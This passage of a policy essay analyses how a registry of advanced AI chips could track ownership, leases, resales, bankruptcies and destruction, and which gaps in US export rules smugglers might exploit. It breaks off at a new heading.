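The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on this kind of rental on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

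"Significant" means a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. At about 15,800 for each H100, the threshold is about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share work over a network as if they were one. Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts could have powered about 17 times the threshold.

The rule also covers changes of use after export. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", so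 the risk is mainly to their future chip deliveries.

The rule has several gaps. For example, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. The developer would have 7,000 H100s in all, but each operator would be below the threshold and unable to see the other nine contracts. If the developer joined the sites into one system, they might count as linked, but an operator would find it hard to tell that its customer had done so.

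The rule also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to chip exports and transfers abroad. Yet CSIS's complaint was that adversaries could rent from American cloud providers.

A third gap is the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. BIS exempted these systems because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, and some of the Chinese companies that drive demand for data centres in South-East Asia, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, both run recommender systems and train language models. To apply the exemption correctly, an operator has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

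The rule also does not create a running list of who is renting how much computing power. With such a list, anyone could notice that a company had failed to ask for a licence.

### Finding out who is behind the owner

One remedy for front companies is to require every registered owner to name its beneficial owner and provide proof. BIS now expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

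The difficulty begins with deciding what counts as ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the firm buying chips. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the buyer:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The buyer would pass under a rule that looked for a stake of at least half, calculated this way. But the Chinese company controls the buyer, because it can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in the buyer. A test based on control would catch this chain but might still miss a friend who holds 51% of the shares and follows instructions.

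In American law, BIS's test refers to a company's "ultimate parent". Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes that lawyers have wondered whether a company can have more than one, and BIS's guidance did not answer that question. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Malaysian company therefore might or might not count as having a Chinese ultimate parent.

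Megaspeed's history also shows that a company's name can reveal little about who controls it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Alice Huang, a former executive, founded the company in 2023, that Nvidia approved it within four days, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name. Megaspeed says Huang has had no role since August 2025, while Singapore says she downplayed her role (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). A registry would have to track a company through changes of name and management, and four days is not long to investigate who controls it.

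Thorough checks require lawyers and investigators in several countries, and sellers have to wait for the result. The checks add little to the price of an order for thousands of chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, but for a university buying one server they would be more trouble than the danger justifies. It therefore makes sense to require them only for purchases above a certain size.

Ownership checks can also cause diplomatic disputes, and governments can trade them away in negotiations, as they can tariffs. In September 2025 BIS adopted an "Affiliates Rule" that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China objected, and the United States agreed that November to suspend the rule for a year. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*.

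### Customer checks by cloud firms

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. CSIS recommends the same duty for cloud companies, together with monitoring of high-risk work. It makes sense to give this duty to the operator, because it is the only one of the five parties that deals with both the chips and the remote customer. In the example, the special company and the landlord might not know the developer's name.

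The United States already requires such checks for some chip exports to China. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 there case by case, but only if the applicant meets conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

The cost is modest for large contracts, since a cloud firm will already know something about a customer from negotiating to supply a thousand GPUs. It rises steeply if the duty covers anyone who rents a GPU for an afternoon with a credit card. Closely monitoring what customers compute would cost even more, and customers would have good reason to object, because their models and data are often their most valuable secrets.

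The stronger objection is that cloud firms earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. A Chinese developer can also rent through a front company, or through a reseller that buys computing power in bulk. The cloud firm then has the same problem as TSMC, a customer whose paperwork looks valid.

The behaviour of Megaspeed's landlords suggests that outside pressure matters more than a company's own vigilance. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, after the American government began investigating. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after the blacklisting, and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days. DayOne's plans for a stock market listing were on hold, and ChinaTechNews reports that it would have to cut all links with Megaspeed to win investors back. After the Bridge episode,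 American banks that had lent to its Malaysian site tightened the wording of their loan documents. Banks may be able to help a registry, because losing financing hurts a data centre more than a fine does.

### Recording large leases as transfers

A registry could treat a large rental like a sale and list the customer on the record until the contract ends. None of the ten operators with 700 H100s each could see the total, but whoever kept the registry could add the contracts together.

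Cloud customers usually rent an amount of computing power rather than particular chips. The operator may move a customer's work between servers several times a day, so updating the entry for every chip would be pointless. It would be simpler to leave the chip entries alone and attach each lease to a site, recording, for example, that a customer has the use of 900 of the 2,000 H100s in a building from March to June.

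The rule would also need to take account of time. The computation a customer can carry out is

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 running at full speed performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 760 of them would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, between seven and eight times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Half as many chips running for twice as long would do the same work. A limit on chip-days (chips multiplied by days) would treat the two contracts alike, whereas a limit on chips alone would exempt the smaller one. Operators already measure usage for billing, so reporting it for contracts above the limit should add little cost.

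The main objection to a list of large leases is that it would contain sensitive information. Anyone with access could see which developers were preparing big training runs, and when, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. Foreign customers might not trust an American agency with the list. CSIS warns that buyers could turn to other suppliers if American chips come with too much American oversight. Its warning is about tracking features built into chips, but customers who disliked those would be unlikely to welcome a record of their rentals.

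Lease records would also omit companies that use their own chips, so the registry would have to presume that an operator is using any capacity it has not reported as rented. An operator that concealed a Chinese customer would then have to claim that it was using the computing power itself, and an inspector could ask to see what it had been doing with 2,000 GPUs.

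## How the record follows a chip that changes hands

A registry entry that was true on the day of a sale becomes false at the next sale unless somebody reports the change. Each sale on a chip's way to its user gives smugglers an opening, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

### The steps of a transfer

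No law prescribes how to record the sale of an AI chip, but the existing proposals contain most of the parts. Put together, they give the following procedure, in which the registrar is whoever keeps the registry:

1. When a chip leaves the packaging plant, the manufacturer files its identifier and becomes responsible for it.
2. Before a sale, the seller sends the registrar a notice with the identifier of every chip, the buyer's name, the destination and the delivery date.
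3. The registrar checks that the buyer is who it claims to be and may lawfully have the chips. The seller stays responsible for them in the meantime.
4. On delivery, the buyer identifies the chips it has received and sends the registrar its own list.
5. If the two lists match, the registrar enters the buyer as the new owner and keeps the old entry as history.
6. If the lists differ, or one is still missing at the deadline, the registrar asks both companies where the chips are.

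The registrar has to compare identifiers because the number of chips can match even when some have been swapped. A seller of eight H100s could replace two with older chips and still deliver eight chips.

*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit body to keep the registry, suggests a deadline of seven days. The body would check a company's identity when it opens an account, so that traders need not repeat the check at every sale. But a company can change after it opens the account. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that checks of this kind can screen a buyer before an export but cannot monitor the buyer afterwards.

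### Who has to report

The simplest design makes the seller responsible for all the reporting. CNAS drafted such a rule in June 2025, based on an American reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. The seller would email BIS a spreadsheet listing each item's serial number, its new owner, the operator of the site it is going to, and the dates of the transfer. The spreadsheet would be due by the end of the following month, so BIS might not learn of a sale on 1 September until 31 October. CNAS believes that BIS could introduce the rule with its existing budget and powers, which is an advantage over the alternatives.

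A seller that has smuggled its chips can name an innocent company as the buyer, so *OHGOOD* would require the buyer to confirm the sale, and preferably the seller too. The buyer can prove that it has the chips by having them sign a message with their secret keys, whereas the seller cannot prove that it no longer has them. Resellers can hardly unpack and install every server they trade, so they would instead confirm from packing lists and labels, which are easy to fake.

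A stricter rule would give a sale no legal effect until the registrar records it. English law treats registered land this way. A buyer that skipped registration could not defend its ownership in court or easily borrow against the chips, so banks and investors would insist on a correct entry. Smugglers' customers would care much less, because they don't expect a foreign court to help them. Each country where people trade chips would also have to change its property law.

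The remaining design makes one central body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, however many times owners resell it.

### A server with eight chips

Suppose a chipmaker sells eight chips to an assembler in Taiwan on 4 January 2027. The assembler builds them into a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore on 1 February. A Malaysian cloud company, the first operator, receives it on 1 March and sells it to a Malaysian broker on 1 September. The broker takes out two chips, sells them to a smuggler, and delivers the server to a second operator in Thailand on 20 September.

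Every handover up to the broker works under all four designs, because all eight identifiers are accounted for each time. After the theft, the broker can either claim to have sold all eight chips to the second operator or report selling six and not mention the other two. The table covers the case where the second operator is honest and checks the chips themselves within seven days, and where the central body requires owners to switch on stored chips for a check within 30 days of receiving them.

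| Design | Broker reports selling eight chips | Broker reports selling six chips |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports | No alarm. The record lists two missing chips under the second operator | No alarm. The record lists two missing chips under the broker |
| Both sides confirm | Alarm by 27 September, when the second operator lists only six | No alarm, because the two lists match |
| No legal effect until registered | Alarm by 27 September, and the sale is not yet valid | No alarm, but nobody else can become legal owner of the two chips |
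| Central body tracks each chip's intended place | Alarm when the second operator switches on the server and two chips do not reply | Alarm on 1 October, when the broker cannot present two chips for their check |

Under seller reporting, officials might discover the false claim only when the second operator resold the server and reported six chips, and they would then suspect the wrong company. CNAS suggested in 2023 that BIS should be able to investigate a chip's previous owners as well as its current one when the chip fails an inspection, which is a good reason to keep old entries.

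A broker who sells chips without reporting it is harder to catch. Comparing two reports of a sale can't reveal a sale that nobody reported, and the broker could claim for years that two chips were still in a cupboard. The remedy is to require owners to account regularly for every chip registered to them, whether or not they have sold any.

Confirmation by both sides also fails if the buyer is part of the scheme. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the company ordering the servers was passing them on to China, so it would have willingly confirmed every delivery. Chips can also leave after the buyer has truthfully confirmed delivery, with no sale on record. This may have happened at Megaspeed. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

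### One body responsible for every chip

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single entity know each chip's intended location and report when the chip is somewhere else, "even if the chip changes hands multiple times". The entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET recommends this to reduce the risk that companies will not comply.

In the example, a location check shows that the chip is in Thailand, but someone has to know whether it should be there. If each seller kept the list for its own customers, the distributor would still expect the server to be in Malaysia and might report a lawful resale as diversion. The broker would know where the server should be, but it would be responsible for reporting any theft of its own.

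Under the Chip Security Act, as the CAIS Action Fund describes it, companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, presents this as a protection against government surveillance. The two approaches are compatible if the single entity that keeps the list is the chip designer. CNAS puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%, so Nvidia could keep most of the list.

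However, Nvidia would then have to report its own customers, which would be a conflict of interest. BIS has no such conflict, but Avellar describes its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and doubts that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. CSET prefers to have a third party certified by BIS run the computers that time the chips' replies, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same kind of body seems the best choice to keep the list, provided it does not depend on Nvidia for income.

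Honest mistakes cause more trouble under central tracking, because a lawful resale that nobody reported looks like a theft. If operators resold 50,000 servers in a year and forgot to report 2% of them, the central body would have 1,000 false leads. BIS carried out about that many end-use checks in 2021 for all controlled goods.

### Small brokers

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists resale by third parties outside China among the remaining gaps in the export controls. CNAS's draft rule would leave much of this trade unrecorded, because it applies only to transfers of more than 100 items in any three-month period. The items are those in export class 4A090, the class for computers. If a server with eight chips counts as one item, a broker could sell 100 servers every three months without reporting any of them:

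100 servers × 4 quarters × 8 chips = 3,200 chips a year

Counting chips instead of servers would help only modestly. CNAS estimated from news reports that an average vendor of restricted chips in China sold about 200 a year, or 50 every three months. A broker supplying one such vendor would still be below the limit, and a larger broker could stay below it by dividing its sales among several companies.

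A reporting threshold of one server seems reasonable for brokers. *OHGOOD* gives a retail price of $40,000 per chip, so the eight chips in one server cost $320,000. The argument for a higher threshold is that reporting burdens small firms, but filling in a line of a spreadsheet is a small part of the work of a sale that size.

*OHGOOD* would let the registrar stop tracking chips sold to low-risk buyers, such as individuals and small laboratories. The retailer would still file an order number so that investigators could trace the sale if the chip later turned up in a large cluster. A large company that bought such chips second-hand would have to put them back on the registry, but a smuggler collecting chips from a hundred small buyers would ignore this rule.

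Conditions attached to the original sale may not help much in tracking a chip that changes hands. American licences for China already require companies to document later users and restrict resale, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute expects these conditions to be hard to enforce because owners can redirect chips after import.

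### Bankruptcies and takeovers

When a company goes bankrupt, a court usually puts an administrator in charge of selling its property. CNAS's draft would make the bankrupt company, as the previous owner, report the sale. But its staff may have left, and a fine won't deter a company that already can't pay its debts. The administrator's main duty is to the creditors, who want a quick sale at a good price.

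The law could instead make the administrator personally responsible for the registry entries. A bank that seizes chips after a missed payment should have the same duty. A rule that unregistered sales have no legal effect would work unusually well in bankruptcy sales, because buyers and lenders want to be sure that nobody else can claim the chips. Before any sale, the registrar could ask for a fresh inventory, because unpaid staff may have taken some chips.

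A takeover leaves even less trace. Suppose a Chinese investor buys all the shares in the special-purpose company that owns 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. The investor now controls the chips, but the company is still their registered owner, so no entry in the registry changes. Nobody sends an invoice for chips or prepares shipping papers either, because the company hasn't sold or moved them.

Under CNAS's draft, a merger or acquisition "may" be a change of ownership if a new entity gains control over the chips, but the draft refers to the ownership structure of the company "possessing" them. In this example, the landlord and the cloud firm possess the chips, while the investor has bought the company that owns them, so the investor's lawyers could argue that nobody has to report anything. The rule should cover a change of control over any owner, holder or operator. One report for the whole company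 would be enough, instead of 2,000 new entries.

Publicly traded companies need a different reporting trigger because their shares trade all day. Requiring a report only when somebody gains control of the company would avoid most of the paperwork, but it would still be difficult to decide what counts as control.

### Repairs, shipping and storage

A chip sent for repair has a new holder but the same owner. Under CNAS's draft, loans and leases are not changes of ownership, but almost any move between addresses is a change of location, even between two buildings of the same company. An operator might therefore have to report both the move to the repairer and the move back. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of Nvidia A100s in heavy use fail each year, so an operator with 10,000 of them would have about 500 failures a year.

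Software could handle these reports if the registrar kept the owner's name unchanged, listed the workshop as a temporary holder, and set a return date. If the chip had not been returned by then, the registrar would ask the workshop for it.

Shipping needs a similar time limit. Between dispatch and delivery, a carrier or customs warehouse holds the chips, and neither buyer nor seller can see them. Leaving the seller responsible until the buyer confirms receipt gives the seller a reason to choose its carrier carefully and chase a late delivery. Signals help little at this stage. Avellar points out that checks based on a chip's response time reveal little while chips are in transit or in warehouses before deployment.

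*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China, because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If they were in servers of eight, switching them on every 30 days would mean unpacking 75,000 servers each time. Inspectors would do better to seal the crates, record which chips each contains, and open a random sample. The owner would report again only when it broke a seal.

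### Countries without a registry

A seller can report that its chips have gone to a country that keeps no registry, but nobody there has to report what happens to them next. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* identifies precedents in American law that might extend a registry abroad. One is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting weapons, which already require American organisations to report certain transfers of defence articles and military technology. Another is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods that companies make abroad with American technology.

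The arms rules are a model for tracking goods, but the organisations that report under them are American, so American courts can punish them. The foreign product rule applies to companies abroad, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. It concluded that the United States would have to expand the rule drastically to require this. The United States could threaten to exclude companies that did not comply from American supply chains, including future supplies of AI chips. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object strongly to such surveillance.

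The threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much less so for a broker that plans to make one large sale and close down. This is another reason to hold the previous owner responsible until a buyer has opened an account with the registrar. An established operator would then hesitate to sell to an unknown broker.

The system for tracking nuclear material offers an alternative to direct American control of a chip registry. *OHGOOD* notes that countries in the nuclear non-proliferation system keep their own registers and share the data with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar system for chips, a Malaysian registrar could visit a broker in Kuala Lumpur and take the broker to a local court, which BIS cannot do. The record would still stop when a chip entered a country that had not joined.

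Under either model, a chip registry would be harder to keep accurate than a car register. A car must display a number plate on public roads, so the police can check it without a search, and its buyer usually needs the papers to drive it legally. The owner of a chip in a private building has no such reason to correct an entry.

For now, American licences provide some of the missing information. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS began in November 2026 to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. An application names the buyer, but BIS would still need a report when that buyer sold the chips to a neighbour.

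### Reasons to report

According to CNAS, chip companies currently have an incentive to know as little as possible about who ends up with their products. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, while negligence and concealment affect civil penalties. Two-sided reporting would change this incentive. Once the registrar has told a seller that its customer never confirmed a delivery, the seller can't easily claim ignorance if it ships to that customer again.

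Fines can be large enough to matter to big companies. BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei, and CNAS calculated that several chip smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought a penalty above $200 million. A small foreign broker may have nothing to seize, so blacklisting it and warning its suppliers would probably have more effect than a fine.

*OHGOOD* also proposes a deposit. A chip's maker would pay about 5% of the chip's price to the registrar, which would return the money in five yearly instalments to whoever was then the registered owner. Unclaimed instalments would point to chips whose records had gone wrong. The scheme needs the cooperation of only a few manufacturers, and it would give an administrator or second-hand buyer a reason to update the entry. But the deposit on a $40,000 chip is only $2,000. CNAS describes an order of smuggled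 servers that cost $120 million for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Its buyer would hardly have noticed losing the deposits, so the scheme is better suited to finding records that owners neglected to update than to catching smugglers.

Rewards for informants could expose the collusion that two-sided reporting misses. CNAS recommends paying them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. On a $200 million penalty, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million, which could tempt almost anyone who had helped with the smuggling to report it. The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, already pays informants the same share, and has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from April 2025, would offer similar rewards for reporting export violations, and the Foundation for American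 Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports it as a further deterrent to smuggling.

CNAS would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. To discourage trivial reports, it suggests paying awards only for violations worth at least $1 million. The theft of two chips from a single server might well fall below that threshold, in which case officials would have to rely on the registry to find it.

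Manufacturers could give buyers a reason to keep the registry correct by repairing chips under warranty only for their registered owners. A buyer of used chips who wanted warranty coverage would then insist that the broker complete the transfer in the registry. The rule would mainly keep legitimate owners' records up to date, because smugglers' customers already manage without official repairs. Manufacturers could also withhold firmware updates from unregistered owners, but they should be slower to do this, because a seller's clerical mistake might leave the new owner running machines with known security flaws.

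## Retirement, loss and destruction

A false report that a chip was destroyed is harder to detect than a false report that it was sold. After a reported sale, somebody is supposed to have the chip, and an inspector can ask to see it. After reported destruction, the registry has no holder or location to check, nobody expects the chip to respond to a signal, and the owner no longer has to account for it. The chip can keep working for years while every remaining entry in the registry passes its checks.

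A registrar can limit the harm from false reports of destruction by permanently keeping the identifiers of chips reported destroyed. If one of these chips later turns up in a repair shop, the entry will show who claimed to have destroyed it. But the operator of a secret data centre would not send chips for official repair and would keep them off any network the registrar could reach.

### Six ways a chip can leave service

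Because "retired" can describe both a destroyed chip and one that still works, a registry needs a separate status for each. Checks should end only for destroyed chips.

| What happened | Evidence it leaves | Status in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| The owner returns a failed chip to the maker | A repair ticket, shipping papers and the maker's receipt | With the maker, until the maker sends it back, resells it or destroys it |
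| The owner strips a server for parts | An incomplete server, and usually the chips themselves | In use or in storage, recorded chip by chip |
| The owner puts the chip in storage | The chip, which an inspector can switch on | In storage, with checks continuing |
| The owner sells the chip as scrap | An invoice, which may give only a weight | Transferred to the scrap dealer |
| The owner loses the chip or a thief takes it | A police report or insurance claim, or nothing | Missing, with the entry left open |
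| The owner deliberately destroys the chip | Fragments, a video or a witness | Destroyed, once the registrar accepts the proof |

Failure is a matter of degree. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times between March 2025 and January 2026. The paper suggests that operators quarantine such servers, give them short jobs, run them more slowly, or retire them before they fail completely. Such a server may work normally between incidents, so it would still be useful to a buyer who could tolerate a few crashes.

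Operators have legitimate reasons to keep spare chips in storage, so they can hide secret sales by reporting the sold chips as spares until someone inspects the storeroom. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a large computing system, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. For an operator that needs 100,000 chips, that is 5,000 to 20,000 spares.

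When an owner reports chips stolen, an insurer can help the registrar check the report, since the insurer has its own reasons to doubt a claim. But an owner who has sold the chips to a smuggler can avoid this check by not filing an insurance claim.

### How often chips fail

If registrars knew the normal failure rate, they could investigate operators who reported too many failures. The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta describes training a language model on 16,384 H100s. The training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Over a year, this would come to:

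faulty GPUs: 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6.1%

faulty GPUs and memory: 220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1%

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* used the same counts to estimate an annual failure rate of around 9%. But the number of interruptions isn't the number of dead chips, because a restart may fix the fault and one bad GPU can interrupt a run several times. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the other interruptions.

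Meta's newer figures are lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions they classified, 155 came from high-bandwidth memory and 50 from faulty GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, the annual rate for the two causes together is:

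2.3 × 365 ÷ 8,000 × 205 ÷ 678 ≈ 3.2%

Most of the improvement is in the rate for faulty GPUs, which fell from 6.1% to about 0.8% a year. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific faults and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The new rate is a poor guide to retirements, because the count omits GPUs that Meta removes before they can interrupt the job. Other interruptions make the count too high, because one server can cause several of them. Meta traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to only seven servers.

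Failure rates reported elsewhere vary even more. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to be removed after installation. Some only need plugging back in, while others go back to Nvidia or its partners. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives a much lower rate for Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years, so fewer than 2% failed each year on average.

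These sources measure different things, from crashed training jobs to permanent chip failures. They give a registrar little basis for rejecting an operator's claim that 6% of its chips failed last year.

### Writing off 6% a year

Suppose a registrar lets an operator of 100,000 chips write off 6% a year without proof:

100,000 × 0.06 = 6,000 chips a year

If only 3% really fail, the operator can sell 3,000 working chips every year. At $50,000 each, the price in the smuggled order that CNAS described, they would bring in $150 million a year. If the operator replaces every chip it writes off, 15,000 working chips will have left the record after five years.

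A government might keep the chips instead. If all 6,000 were working H100s running at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit a single training run to that number of operations.

If chips failed independently of each other, better statistics would expose a large operator that cheated on this scale. With a normal failure rate of 3%, an operator with 100,000 chips would expect 3,000 failures, with a standard deviation of about 54, so even 3,200 would look suspicious. In practice, one bad batch or a broken cooling system can damage many chips at once. Titan's GPUs, for example, failed more often at the top of its cabinets, where the air was warmer. An operator with too many failures could therefore blame its cooling, whether or not that was the cause.

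False failure reports would be much harder to detect from small operators than from large ones. An operator with 1,000 chips would expect 30 failures a year, and roughly one honest operator in twenty would have 40 or more by chance. If a hundred such operators each reported ten working chips as failed every year, 1,000 chips a year would go untracked without any operator looking very unusual. A registrar should therefore ask for evidence about each chip and use failure rates only to choose which operators to inspect first.

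### Forms of proof

The cheapest option is a recycler's certificate, a signed statement that the recycler has destroyed a batch of chips. If the certificate gives only a weight or a number of boards, the owner can send worthless boards and keep the chips. A list of chip identifiers is better, but the recycler works for the owner and could make far more from selling a working chip than from shredding it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and a cooperative recycler might be no harder to find. The certificate is mainly useful because it names someone to prosecute if a chip reappears.

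To show that a chip is out of use, the owner could send the registrar the part that carries the serial number. If that part is the circuit board, this proves little, because a workshop can move the chip to another board first. Sending the die is much stronger evidence, since the chip cannot calculate without it. The registrar still has to identify the die it receives. A chip that no longer works cannot sign a message or run a fingerprinting program, so its identity would have to be readable on the silicon itself. Otherwise the owner could send a die that had failed testing at the factory. To prevent this, manufacturers would have to account for their rejects as well.

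An inspector who watches a chip being shredded can be sure that it will never work again, but also needs to confirm that it is the registered chip. If the chip still works, the inspector can switch it on, check its signature and keep it in sight until it is shredded. If it has already failed, the inspector has to rely on its label, and the owner could have put an H100's sticker on an old gaming card. Witnessed shredding is therefore the best proof of destruction for surplus chips that still work, but it is weaker proof for failed chips, and failure is the more plausible excuse for a dishonest owner to give for retiring a chip.

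The registrar can make false reports of dead chips easier to detect by keeping a log of each chip's signed replies. If 500 chips all answered normally on Monday and the owner reported them dead on Tuesday, an inspector should open some of the packages before anyone shreds them. To reduce travel, owners could keep dead chips in sealed crates until a quarterly visit. An operator with 3,000 failures a year would have about 750 chips to inspect at each visit.

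A maker that accepts a $40,000 chip as a trade-in, for credit or a replacement, has a commercial reason to check what it receives. It also knows the design better than any inspector and may be able to identify a chip that no longer starts. But its receipt proves only that the chip has changed hands. The maker can repair the chip and sell it again, so it should take over the chip's registry entry and report what it does with the chip.

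For export controls, it seems sufficient to require a receipt from the chipmaker for ordinary warranty returns and a witness when large batches are shredded. A treaty between rival states would need inspectors in both cases.

### Refurbished chips and scrap

Owners also retire working chips. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 uses twice as much electricity as an A100 but does five times as much work. An operator with a limited power supply could therefore gain by replacing functioning A100s. But A100s still have a market. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, and customers can still easily rent A100s.

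Scrap can contain many working chips. Suppose an operator scraps 50 eight-chip servers because one chip in each has failed. The other 350 chips work, and a refurbisher could use them to fill 43 servers. If the registrar had marked all 400 chips as destroyed when the operator sold the scrap, the registry would wrongly list the 350 working chips as destroyed even if the refurbisher was honest, and nobody would be looking for them if the refurbisher was not.

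The registry can fix this by keeping each entry open under the refurbisher's name and adding the new board number after the rebuild. The refurbisher would also have to account for the 50 failed chips. This would make scrap dealers part of the reporting system, although many may never have dealt with export controls.

A registrar could avoid much of this work by dropping old models from the registry. The outline for an international non-profit registrar suggests relaxing or ending registration for older generations as they become obsolete for leading AI work. But old chips could still be dangerous, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a factor of three a year, a task that takes 10,000 A100s today would take about 40 in five years.

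### What the proposals require

The non-profit outline proposes updating the register when a chip is destroyed, damaged beyond use, lost or stolen. It does not specify any proof, but suggests that reports of large numbers of chips might justify an in-depth investigation. It predicts few such reports, because owners look after valuable equipment and usually sell old chips when they upgrade. But the high price of chips also makes false reports more profitable, and a dishonest owner could try to avoid investigation by reporting only a few chips at a time.

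In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an allied registry that would follow chips "from fabrication to data centre to destruction". It could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, none of which is a recycler. The latest holder would be responsible for a diverted chip, and random audits would check the records. Belfield gives no procedure for destruction, so it is unclear what a holder would have to show before its responsibility ended.

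The 2025 treaty draft has the strictest rule. It counts broken, defective and surplus chips as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, which rightly puts the burden of proof on the owner. Countries may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell components without permission. But the draft leaves the details, including how an inspector would identify a dead chip, to an unwritten annex. Its commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which countries declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Dead chips of the same model look alike, so inspectors would find them harder to tell apart than chemical plants.

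Another clause in the draft makes false write-offs more tempting. It lets the treaty's council cap annual chip production at a level that allows for the replacement of old chips and for modest growth. If the council based the cap on reported retirements, a country that falsely reported 6,000 chips as destroyed could keep them and also justify production of 6,000 more.

In the United States, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed chip security rules that mention "disposal" without defining it. A company could meet the security requirement by regularly attesting that all its chips were accounted for, but only if it certified that it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. The amendment specifies who must carry out or supervise repairs but not disposal, so a company might argue that choosing a reputable recycler was enough.

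The amendment would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. Since a destroyed chip has neither, the department would have to decide for itself whether to delete the entry or keep it in case a chip reported destroyed reappears.

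## Checking that the record is true

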